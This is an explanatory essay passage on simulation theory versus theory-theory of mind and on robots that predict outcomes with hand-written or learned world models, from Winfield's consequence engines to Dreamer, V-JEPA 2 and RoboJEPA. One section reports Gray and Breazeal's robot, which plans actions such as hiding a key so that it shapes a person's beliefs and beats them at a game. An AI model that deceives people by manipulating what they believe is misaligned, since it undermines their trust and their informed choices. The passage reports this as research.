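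Simulation is therefore more economical, but Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, gives a stronger argument for it. The nurse's conclusions depend on what her beliefs are about. If she learns that the lift is out of order and that the trolley is too wide for the side door, her next thought will follow from facts about lifts and doors. A theory that could predict such thoughts would have to cover how people reason about every subject, including which background facts they treat as relevant, and nobody has managed to write one. Someone who can think about lifts and doors can work out what follows without such a theory. Heal accepts that people also know some generalities, such as that beliefs and desires lead to actions. She also accepts that we cannot predict by simulation how a drug will affect someone's mood, because a drug does not act by giving people reasons.

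Goldman and Gordon disagree about how a simulation ends. Goldman holds that I notice by introspection that I have reached a pretend decision, recognize what kind of mental state it is, and project it onto the nurse. Gordon thinks introspection is unnecessary, because I can find out whether she believes that the corridor is clear by imagining being her and asking whether the corridor is clear. This dispute matters little for robots, since a program can read any value from a simulated controller.

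Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends entirely on what I know about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that other people are like me in a way that a bridge is not, so the same process can run in me as in them. Their reply is reasonable when one person simulates another, but it gives little support to the idea of a robot simulating a nurse, because a robot and a nurse are much less alike.

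### How this relates to Hesslow's theory

According to both theories, the brain reuses its ordinary processes offline. Hesslow's theory is about what I would perceive if I acted. To predict someone else this way, I also have to start from her situation, keep my own knowledge out of the simulation and attribute the outcome to her. Covert action and anticipation alone do not explain any of these steps.

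Either theory could be true without the other. People might plan their own actions as Hesslow describes but predict other people by rules. Or they might simulate other people's decisions through a process that does not involve suppressed movements. Evidence that imagining a walk resembles walking therefore does not show that we understand other people by imagining being them.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a simulation. For Goldman, the simulated state must resemble the real one, while Susan Hurley argued that it must come from reusing the mechanism that produces the real one. Someone who cannot visualize might know enough about vision to calculate exactly what another person sees. Her result would resemble the other person's experience, but on Hurley's definition she would not have simulated it. Hesslow's theory meets Hurley's condition, but a robot that calculates a nurse's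 path with a physics engine does not, however accurate the path is.

### The argument from error

Saxe's main argument against simulation is that people misjudge others in consistent ways. She compares this to a mistake about physics. When asked where a rubber ring will land after it leaves a spiral water slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving, although the ring would fly straight ahead as it fell. Someone experimenting with a scale model would also make errors, but on both sides of the right answer, so errors that all go in the same direction suggest that people are using a false theory.

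In one of her examples, a four-year-old and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. They see a bead being moved, under cover, from the round dish to a bag. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult does not. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red, and none say yellow. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know, while one who forgot to set her own knowledge aside would say green. Children might say red if they applied the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

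Adults make consistent errors in predicting others too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People took about as much credit for the good events as blame for the bad ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who did not know the couples expected this even more strongly.

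Defenders of simulation usually reply that the process works but people give it the wrong inputs, which explains why we tend to assume that others know what we know. Saxe answers that, in the bead and marriage examples, defenders must also explain why the inputs are wrong in these particular ways. If people select the inputs using beliefs about how minds work, the theory becomes a mixture of simulation and theory-theory.

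Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, propose that adults fail to simulate other people's biases because they do not share those people's emotions at the time. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest available. When Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students, none of them expected more than 3 per cent to go that far. The students were calm and had no experimenter giving them orders, so on this account they simulated the decision without the pressure to obey.

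Short and Riggs also discuss students who were asked to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused thought only 27 per cent would. We would expect this if people predict others by starting from themselves.

Short and Riggs's account fits Milgram's students better than the married couples. A simulation that leaves out a bias would make people expect others to be too rational, but the spouses predicted a bias that was not there. Short and Riggs think emotional differences can explain both kinds of error, and a limited capacity to process information can explain the children's answers. For the spouses, a belief that people are generally self-serving seems a simpler explanation. The account can be tested, because if it is right, people who feel some of the pressure themselves should predict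 obedience better.

Most researchers now accept a mixture of both theories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes. Forgetting is one case where knowledge seems necessary. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) describes a man who goes to his gym on a Monday, finds it closed and remembers that it is a national holiday. I can simulate his trip by leaving the holiday out of my reasoning. But forgetting a holiday does not feel like anything, so I need to know what forgetting is to understand that he forgot.

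### What is left of the case from mirror neurons

In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues described cells in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey performed an action, such as grasping, and when it watched someone else perform it. Researchers later called them mirror neurons and recorded similar cells in people. In 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposed that such cells might be part of the mechanism for simulating other minds. Some researchers went further and argued that mirror neurons let an observer understand another person's intentions directly.

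A major difficulty is that the same movement can serve many intentions. A person who grasps a cup may be about to drink from it or clear it away. Saxe proposed a test in which a person reaches for an apple without knowing that it is gone. If mirror neurons represent reasons for acting, they should respond even though the hand is reaching into empty space. In *Simulation trouble*, Gallagher (2007) adds that a mechanism that only copies another person's state cannot explain how I recognize an emotion I do not share.

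Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, tried to separate identifying an action from identifying the intention behind it. They showed 36 people pictures of hands miming actions and asked whether a phrase matched each picture. Some phrases described the movement, such as "to turn", and others its purpose, such as "to open". Magnetic pulses over the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area associated with mirror neurons, slowed answers to about 885 milliseconds on average, compared with 788 when the pulses went to the top of the head. Answers about movements slowed by about 102 milliseconds and answers about purposes by about 93. The more the pulses disrupted a person's judgments of movements, the more they disrupted that person's judgments of purposes. People therefore probably needed to identify the movement before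 they could work out its purpose.

In a second experiment, Thompson and colleagues scanned people's brains during the same task. Mirror-neuron areas responded when people identified movements. When people identified purposes, areas used to think about mental states made a separate contribution, but mirror-neuron areas did not. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) similarly conclude from a wider range of studies that mirror-neuron areas help people distinguish types of grip and copy body movements, but not infer intentions.

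A narrower version of the original claim still has defenders. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes mirror neurons that respond more strongly when a monkey grasps something to eat it than when it grasps something to put it elsewhere. It also cites evidence that people move slightly differently depending on what they intend, and an observer's motor system could use these differences to infer intentions. But Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) reports that mirror neurons have dropped out of scientific discussion since 2015, when Gallese debated one of his leading critics in New York.

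The simulation theory of mind does not depend on mirror neurons, since Gordon, Heal and Goldman proposed it before anyone had described them. Research on emotions now supports it better. People with Huntington's disease often have trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it in faces, even when they can see the faces well and know what disgust is. They can still recognize it from other visual clues, which suggests that people use simulation to recognize disgust in faces and knowledge to recognize it from the other clues. Hesslow's theory is also little affected. Heyes and Catmur conclude that mirror neurons acquire their properties largely through learned associations between seeing and doing, and his theory relies on the same kind of learning.

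### When two robots step the same way

Winfield applies the debate to robots in his 2018 paper on artificial theory of mind. His robots always simulate themselves by running a copy of their own controller. In the version he calls "ST+TT" (simulation theory plus theory-theory), a robot predicts other agents with a simple rule, such as that they will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. In "ST+ST", the robot predicts another agent by running its own controller from that agent's position.

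Winfield classes most of his experiments as ST+TT, including the corridor experiment and the ethical robots. The rule a robot uses to predict another agent need not be completely rigid. In some experiments, the ethical robot called out "danger!" to the proxy. If the proxy replied that it had understood, the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. Winfield points out that people probably also use very simple models of strangers on a pavement.

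In the pedestrian experiment, two robots with identical consequence engines approached each other. Each predicted that the other would continue in a straight line, turning only to avoid an obstacle. In four of five runs they passed without trouble, usually after one robot turned first. In the fifth, each wrongly predicted that the other would keep going straight, so both turned at the same moment into each other's path and sidestepped for a while before getting past.

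Five runs are too few to show how often this happens. In a later Robohub post, *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), Winfield reports that it happened in between one in five and one in ten trials, all of them in simulation. In one example, the robots got past each other only after each had turned five times, and Winfield did not yet know what ended the deadlock. Small differences in timing or direction may have ended it by eventually letting one robot turn before the other.

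Winfield says that the experiment demonstrates false beliefs. The robots did have false expectations, but psychologists usually test a harder ability, which is attributing to someone else a belief that one knows to be false. In a standard test, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. To pass, a child must say that Sally will look in the basket. Neither pedestrian robot represented what the other expected.

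Giving each robot a model of the other's engine would seem to solve the problem, but the computing time grows quickly. Take the earlier figures of 30 possible actions, 10-second simulations, two decisions a second and a simulator that runs 600 times faster than real time. In each of the robot's 30 simulations, the other robot would make 20 decisions, and each decision would require 30 simulations of its own:

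30 × 20 × 30 = 18,000 simulations, or about 5 minutes of computing

If the imagined robot also imagined the first robot's engine, the number would grow by another factor of 600, and one decision would take about 50 hours. In principle this regress never ends, so a designer has to stop it by assuming that the innermost robot follows a simple rule.

Even with unlimited computing power, the robots might still fail to get past each other. A robot will step aside if it expects the other to go straight on, but can go straight on if it expects the other to step aside. If both expect the other to step aside, they head for a collision, because each has underestimated by one step how far ahead the other looks. A shared convention, such as always passing on the left, would work better, and neither robot would need to simulate the other's thoughts.

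### Working out a goal from a detour

Vanderelst and Winfield's imitation experiment belongs to ST+ST. A red robot watches a blue one drive somewhere and then has to imitate what the blue robot was trying to do, which may not require the same movements. To infer the blue robot's goal, the red robot considers goals that could explain what it saw. For each one, it simulates how it would have reached that goal itself and compares the result with the blue robot's actual path.

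The researchers tested three conditions and show three runs of each:

| What the blue robot does | What the red robot infers | What the red robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to its goal | The destination is the goal | Drives straight there |
| Makes a detour although the direct path is clear | The detour is a goal in itself | Makes the detour too |
| Makes a detour because an obstacle blocks the direct path | Only the destination is the goal | Drives straight there |

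Suppose the direct path is 1 metre long and the observed robot takes a detour of 1.4 metres. If the direct path is clear, the red robot would have driven only 1 metre to reach the destination, so the destination does not explain the extra 0.4 metres. If an obstacle blocks the direct path, the red robot would also have driven 1.4 metres, so the destination explains the whole detour. A robot that only copied movements would make the detour in both cases.

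The method assumes that the blue robot moves efficiently. If a faulty wheel pulled the blue robot off course, the red robot might infer that the place where it ended up was its goal. This resembles the over-optimistic view of human reasoning that Saxe describes. The red robot simulates with its own controller but needs the assumption of efficiency to interpret the result, so Winfield's label of "pure simulation" slightly overstates the role of simulation.

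Yiannis Demiris of Imperial College London and his colleagues used a robot's motor system to recognize actions as they happen. *Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions* (Demiris and Khadhouri, 2006) describes an architecture called HAMMER, after the initials of the title. HAMMER pairs an inverse model, g, with a forward model, f, for each action the robot can perform.

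When the robot watches a person, it feeds the person's current state, x(t), into all the pairs at once. Each inverse model works out the command it would give if the robot were in that state and performing its action. These commands remain covert actions. Each forward model then predicts the next state, and the robot compares the predictions with what the person actually does. In a simple version, the error of pair i is

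e(i) = |x(t+1) − f(i)(x(t), g(i)(x(t)))|

Suppose a hand is at the 30-centimetre mark on a shelf, with a cup at 0 and a phone at 60. The pair for reaching the cup predicts that the hand will next be at 25, and the pair for reaching the phone predicts 35. The hand moves to 26. The errors are 1 and 9 centimetres, so the robot becomes more confident that the hand is reaching for the cup. After several such steps, it picks the pair that has predicted best.

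The leading pairs can also direct the robot's attention to the information they need, such as the position of the hand, and Demiris and Khadhouri report that this significantly improves performance. Demiris and Dearden describe how a robot can learn the models by exploring its own movements and then use them to understand other agents.

HAMMER uses the robot's motor system to identify actions, which is roughly what researchers still credit mirror-neuron areas with doing. It also has the same difficulty. If the robot has one pair of models for drinking from a cup and another for clearing it away, both may predict the reach equally well, and the robot can't tell which action it is seeing until the hand lifts the cup. If it has no pair for an action, it can only choose the closest one it has.

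### Simulating what a person can see

If a person's next action depends on what she has noticed, predicting her path may not be enough. In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) based the robot Leonardo on the idea that it can infer others' behaviour and mental states with the same processes that produce its own. They cite work by Gallese and Goldman and by Barsalou.

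Gray and Breazeal (2014), in *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action*, extended this to planning. Their robot simulates the immediate future in geometric detail, including what a person will see from their position. It then models how this will change the person's beliefs, and chooses its action accordingly. To hide a key, for example, the robot could simulate putting it behind a box and beside the box. The person would see the key only if it were beside the box, so the robot would put it behind. In an earlier paper with the same title, Gray and Breazeal demonstrated the system in a game where the robot tried to beat a person by influencing their beliefs.

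This comes much closer to the test with Sally's ball than the pedestrian experiment does, because the robot keeps its own view of the world separate from the person's. It also includes one level of the regress. According to *Mental State Manipulation*, MIT Media Lab's description of the project, the robot takes into account that the person is drawing similar conclusions about the robot.

### Agents that are not like the robot

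A robot can predict another agent by running its own controller from that agent's position only if the agent would behave in the same way. All of Winfield's experiments used robots of the same type, although he programmed some of them differently. A NAO that walks at 8 centimetres per second and simulates a nurse as another NAO would expect her to cover 24 centimetres in three seconds. At an ordinary walking pace she covers about 4 metres. The designer can correct the simulated nurse's speed, but also has to correct what she can step over, what she finds urgent and when she gets tired. Each correction requires knowledge about people, and after enough of them the simulation depends on theory as much as Dennett's imagined bridge does.

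Gray and Breazeal reply that people and robots are at least both embodied agents that sense the physical world and act on it. This similarity justifies using simulation for some questions. A box blocks a person's view of a key much as it blocks a camera's, so the robot can use geometry to work out what the person sees. The similarity is much less useful for predicting what the person will decide to do. If Short and Riggs are right that people mispredict each other because they do not share the same emotions, a robot without emotions should predict people even less accurately.

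People have the same difficulty understanding robots. Winfield points out that a care robot may come with a model of elderly people, while the person it looks after has no model of the robot, or a wrong one. He suggests that robots could explain themselves by telling stories. In his thought experiment, robot A tests an action in its consequence engine and describes the result aloud, for example, "If I had turned left I would have collided with a wall." Robot B converts the sentence back into an action and runs it in its own engine, much as it would one of its own actions. The story counts as history if robot A carried out the action and as fiction if it did not. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) credits the idea to the psychologist Richard Gregory, who told Winfield that he would be onto something "when your robots start telling each other stories".

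A care robot that remembered what it had simulated and done could answer "Why did you just do that?" by describing the simulation that led to its choice. It could answer "What would you do if I fell down?" by simulating the fall and reporting what it did in the simulation. Robot B can understand robot A's story because both have the same simulation engine and give words the same meanings. But a person cannot run the robot's controller, so the explanations would help her mainly by teaching her rules about how the robot behaves.

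Robots can also learn to predict other agents without assuming that those agents are like them. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues had one artificial agent observe others and learn a model that predicted their behaviour. Winfield counts this as theory-theory, since the observer learns rules about the others instead of putting itself in their place. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) review how robots predict people and point out that a robot can forecast someone's actions with or without a model of that person's goals. A network trained on the paths of thousands of people walking through a hospital may predict a nurse's path well without representing what she wants. But if she does something that none of those people did, such as running back because an alarm has gone off, the network has no model of her goal and no controller like hers to help it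 work out where she will go.

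## Learning the model: from body models to world models

A simulator written by hand describes the robot as its designers built it. If part of a leg breaks off, the simulator still predicts the steps of an intact robot, so a gait that works in simulation may fail on the real one. In 2006 Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body, and did so again after it was damaged. Roboticists have since extended learned models from the robot's body to whatever is in view of its cameras.

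### Rival models of one body

The robot had eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its program contained a physics simulator and a stock of body parts, but no plan of how the parts fitted together. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded the tilt. The program then searched for arrangements of these parts that would have tilted the same way and kept 15 candidates, each a small simulation.

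Many different bodies fit a single reading, so the program looked for the movement for which the candidate models' predictions differed most. If every candidate predicted a tilt of 5 degrees when the front legs bend, bending them would not help the program choose between candidates. But if half predicted 2 degrees and half predicted 20 when a hind leg swings out, a single swing would give evidence against half of them. The robot made the chosen movement, the program revised its candidates, and the cycle ran 16 times. The program then searched in simulation for a way to move the best candidate forward and sent the resulting commands to the real motors.

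The researchers ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that chose movements at random. All three had the same number of movements and about the same computing time. The program found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of the 30 runs, while the random versions found it in 7 and 8. The researchers then removed part of a leg, leaving 9.7 centimetres. The program's estimate of the remaining length was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions.

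The program still got the robot's body wrong in more than half of its runs, and the researchers generated gaits only from the run whose candidate models agreed best with each other. Using the model from that run, the robot moved forward consistently, though not exactly as far as predicted. After the damage, the program adjusted only the sizes of the parts, so it could discover a shortened leg but not a leg that had come loose and jammed somewhere else. Its great advantage was that each run took only 16 real movements, along with about 250,000 simulations, whereas the researchers estimated that trial and error on a physical robot would take hundreds or thousands of tests.

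### Self-models from cameras

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group trained neural networks to model a robot's body from images. Rao (2022) describes one robot that learned through practice what its own body could do. Boyuan Chen, who worked on it, said that robots need to take care of themselves, so they have to understand their bodies. In a demonstration from Columbia Engineering, an arm used its learned self-model to reach for a sphere without touching a block in the way. The robot has to predict what space its arm will fill in each position so that the program can reject any movement that would hit the block.

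*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) reduces the training data to brief, raw video. From it, the robots learn their shape, how they move and how their motors control them, without a prior description of their joints. They can use the resulting simulation to plan movements and recover from damage. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

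Like ReaCog's body model, a self-model covers only the robot. To predict whether a cup next to its hand will fall over, a robot needs a world model, which is a forward model of its surroundings. Today a world model is usually a neural network that learns from video or from the robot's own experience.

Robots use world models in two ways. Some practise in the model beforehand, which produces a controller that acts without simulating anything. Others run the model each time they make a decision, as Winfield's robots did with their consequence engine.

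### Practising in imagination

Around 1990, Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, an architecture in which an agent learns from real experience, uses it to improve its model, and also learns from imagined experience that the model generates. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published an influential version with neural networks, and Danijar Hafner and colleagues followed it with a series of programs called Dreamer. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trace the series from the original Dreamer in 2020, through a version that mastered Atari video games, to DreamerV3 in 2023, which succeeded in a wide range of domains with the same settings.

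A program can play a video game millions of times, but a real robot can't practise nearly as much. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) tested Dreamer on four real robots, without a hand-written simulator or human demonstrations. On each robot, a network called the actor chose actions while the program stored what happened and, in parallel, trained a world model on this stored experience. The model compressed camera images and other readings into a short code, and learned to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and the action. Starting from stored situations, the program then used the model to simulate thousands of short sequences of actions, and adjusted the actor to earn more reward in them.

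Each rollout had 16 steps. A walking robot that receives 20 commands a second covers only 0.8 seconds in that time, which is too short to get up from the floor. A third network, the critic, therefore estimated how much reward would still follow after the rollout ended. For a rollout that stops after n steps, the estimated total is

return = r(1) + γ r(2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(n) + γⁿ v(n+1)

Here r is the predicted reward at each step, v is the critic's estimate for the state where the rollout ends, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dreamer averages this total over different values of n. The total depends mostly on the critic when n is small and on the world model when n is large, so averaging keeps Dreamer from relying too heavily on either.

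One of the robots was an arm that had to move balls from one bin to another. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin, and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. If a rollout ends while the arm is carrying a ball across, the predicted rewards add up to only 1, but a good critic adds nearly 10 for the expected drop. Within eight hours, the arm was moving 2.5 balls a minute, close to the speed of people controlling it with a joystick. Two learning programs without a world model learned only to pick up a ball and drop it in the same bin.

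The four-legged robot started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and in 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. A standard method without a world model, given the same training time, learned only to roll over. But on a wheeled robot that had to drive to a fixed spot, a model-free method did about as well as Dreamer, so the advantage depends on the task. The walking result also comes from a single training run.

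Another arm had trained after dark and lost its skill at sunrise, because the new light made its camera images look very different. It recovered after about five more hours of practice. A robot that searched with a fixed model could not have recovered this way, because its experience would not have changed the model.

Practice in imagination reduces real trial and error but does not replace it. DayDreamer's walking robot still learned partly by trying to walk and falling over, which makes it partly a Skinnerian creature in Dennett's terms. Wu and colleagues mention that many hours of such learning wear out the hardware.

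### Searching at the moment of choice

V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, learned mostly from internet video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder network on more than a million hours of it. The network learned to predict hidden parts of a video as a compact code instead of as pixels. Predicting pixels requires guessing the position of every leaf on a tree, but a code can leave out such details and keep the path of a moving object.

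Internet video does not record which motor commands caused what. The researchers therefore trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm's hand moved. This network, called V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), is the forward model. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts, and nobody had labelled which were which.

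To use the system, a person gives the robot a picture of the result they want, such as a cup in the gripper. The robot then chooses its next movement as follows:

1. The encoder turns the present camera image and the goal picture into codes.
2. The program draws 800 candidate actions at random. Each consists of seven numbers, which specify changes in the hand's position, its angle and the opening of the gripper.
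3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the code of the image that would follow, using a rollout if the candidate is a sequence of actions.
4. The program measures how far each final predicted code is from the goal code.
5. It keeps the candidates that came closest and calculates their average and spread.
6. It draws 800 new candidates around that average and repeats steps 3 to 5, for ten rounds in all.
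7. The robot carries out the first action of the final average, takes a new picture and starts again at step 1.

Steps 2 to 6 are the cross-entropy method, a general search technique from the 1990s. The first round tries hand movements in every direction. If the ideal movement is 6 centimetres to the left, the best of these might lie between 3 and 9 centimetres to the left. The second round samples mostly from that range, and later rounds narrow it towards 6 centimetres.

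The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a controller that had learned to imitate human demonstrations and chose its actions without a rollout. Each figure is the percentage of successes in 20 trials:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
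| Carry a cup to a position | 75 | 15 |
| Carry a box to a position | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the search. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings, far more than V-JEPA 2-AC, but it lacked V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, which was trained on a million hours of video. Training an imitating controller on top of the same encoder would have been a fairer test.

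The search was also modest. In the tests for which Assran and colleagues report the planning time, the robot looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand at most about 13 centimetres. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the robot didn't have to work out that it must grasp the object before carrying it. Moving in short steps and taking a new picture after each one also made up for errors in the model. In one reaching test, the action that the model rated best pointed in the right direction but went only about half as far as it should have, an error that a robot can correct with its next movement.

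V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. The researchers also tried Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, which took 4 minutes per action with only a tenth as many candidate actions. Each pick-and-place takes 18 actions, which means about 5 minutes of computing with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. Cosmos reached the right position in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place.

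V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to the camera's position. The base of the arm was often out of view, so the model had to infer which way "left" was from the image alone. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

### Larger models and harder tasks

V-JEPA 2's successor does without the intermediate pictures. Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Their largest model has 8 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC. They gave a real arm one picture of the final result and compared it with two controllers from the π0 family, which follow written instructions and act without searching. These are the success rates in per cent:

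| Controller | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, because the controllers received their goals in different forms and had different training. They suspect that the π0 controllers did badly at lifting because the word "lift" rarely appears in their training data. A system that gets its goal as a picture avoids that problem. But on the longest task, where the robot must grasp, carry and release in order, the controllers that did not search did clearly better.

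In simulated kitchens, models learned abilities in a consistent order as the researchers used more computing power for training. They first learned to move the hand, then to move it without dropping an object, then to go round an obstacle, and last to push an object towards a target. Going round an obstacle is hard because the hand must first move away from the goal. Larger models became reliably better at this only when the researchers trained each model to predict ten steps from its own previous predictions, instead of two. Small models still got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle, but the larger ones learned to go round it. Jirenhed's robots, selected for accurate single-step predictions, had a similar problem.

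More computing alone will probably not solve the remaining problems. Prediction error fell smoothly as training increased, but it flattened towards a level that the largest models had nearly reached. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will require more varied robot data.

Slot-JEPA instead represents the scene with a separate code for each object. According to *Slot-JEPA* (2026), it achieved 86 per cent planning success on a robot-arm benchmark, compared with 35 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1. Part of the gain came from a better predictor, which alone raised V-JEPA 2.1 to 58 per cent.

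### World models as checkers

Many systems in 2026 use another program to propose plans and the world model to check them. They resemble the consequence engine, except that their simulator is learned instead of written by hand. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both images and text) proposes how to carry out an instruction such as "Put the red block to the left of the blue block". The world model predicts where the blocks would end up, and a critic accepts or rejects the plan. In one example, the world model predicted that the first plan would put the red block in the wrong place, so the robot carried out the second plan.

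Across six tasks on a real robot, a vision-language model that checked its plans with a world model succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 32 for the vision-language model alone. With a different world model that generated unreliable images, it succeeded in only 28, so a bad simulator can fail to help or even make performance worse. The successful check added 24 seconds to each planning call, which took 3.4 seconds without a world model.

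Other systems score simulated videos. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a general world model for robots on a large collection of videos of people. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses this model to generate a video for each candidate action, and a separate network estimates from the video whether the task will succeed. Training DreamDojo to represent the effects of actions more faithfully raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points on a task in which a two-armed robot had to open a bin and throw away two items. The rest of the system stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the better predictions. *World Action Planner* (2026) also corrects the proposed movements. It simulates a movement, fixes large mistakes using feedback from a vision-language model, and then tests small variations in the world model to find the best one.

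The humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026) predicts what its camera would see for each candidate action before it touches an object. The program first rejects candidates that would exceed the robot's reach or that match a recorded failure. It scores the rest by their predicted progress, such as how high the object rises. If no candidate passes the checks, the program leaves the decision to a general AI model instead of picking the least bad option. After the robot acts, real sensor readings show whether the action worked.

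### Acting without a rollout

The fastest robots of 2026 act without searching. World-action models learn to predict the future and to produce actions in the same training, and can then act directly. On three tasks with a real arm, the model in *M-WAM* (2026) succeeded 47 per cent of the time, twice as often as its best competitor. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) speeds up two existing models of this kind. On five real tasks, the average success rate rose from 36 to 53 per cent for one and from 34 to 71 per cent for the other. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a controller that learned by imitation to predict actions together with their results, and responds in about 20 milliseconds.

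| System | What it does before acting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, tested by Assran and colleagues | Searches over predicted video | 4 minutes per action |
| *Verify2Act* | Checks proposed plans | 24 seconds added per planning call |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Searches over predicted codes | 16 seconds per action |
| RoboJEPA | Searches several steps ahead, on several processors | Several seconds per plan |
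| *RealtimeWAM* | Computes actions directly | 24 to 65 milliseconds |
| *JEPA Policy* | Computes actions directly | 20 milliseconds |

The times are not strictly comparable, because a planning call in Verify2Act covers a whole task while one in V-JEPA 2-AC chooses a single short movement. Still, DayDreamer's walking robot could not have searched as V-JEPA 2-AC does, because it needed a command every 50 milliseconds and V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds is 320 times as long.

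Search is still useful even when a trained controller is faster. A controller trained in advance is limited to the goals it was trained for, while the same world model can be used for any goal that someone can photograph. Checking a plan for half a minute is also reasonable if the robot might otherwise drop a patient's medicine. A robot catching a falling cup has no time to search, so it must do its simulating beforehand.

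### Plans that work only in the model

A search returns the plan with the best predicted result. The prediction can be good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the score doesn't show which. The more plans a program tries, the more likely it is to find one whose result the model overestimates.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Out of every 1,000 random plans, let 10 really reach the goal, and let the model correctly predict that they will end 2 centimetres from its centre. One more plan runs into a wall, but the model wrongly predicts that it will end exactly at the centre. The remaining 989 fail, and the model predicts that they will. The program picks the plan with the best prediction, so it picks the one that hits the wall whenever it comes across it:

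| Plans tried | Chance that the chosen plan works |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 300 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A longer search helps at first because it is more likely to find a good plan. Beyond some point it makes the actual result worse, even though the model has not changed and the predicted result keeps improving.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found the same rise and fall in published world models. In one simulated task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The researchers carried out the best plan after each of the first 30 rounds of search. After 11 rounds, 56 per cent of the plans worked. This fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In one case, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong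 side of the wall.

They compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are images adjusted until an image classifier labels a meaningless pattern as a cat with high confidence. Of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven went on to fail on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had already solved. The others failed on few or none.

These results seem to conflict with *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which found that a wider search helped. In a simulated task where the agent pushes a block into place, the success rate rose from 12.5 per cent with 320 candidates to 67.4 per cent with 9,000. But Tian and colleagues also found few lost problems on that task. If the model's estimate of a plan is rarely far off, the success rate may keep rising even in a long search.

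Zhang and Li also show that a planner can have a high success rate even when its model ranks plans poorly. In a simulated maze, a small search ended with at least one working plan among its candidates in 90 per cent of episodes, but the plan that the model ranked first worked in only 56 per cent. After a large search, the top plan did no better than one picked at random from the final candidates, but most of those candidates were good, so the choice hardly mattered.

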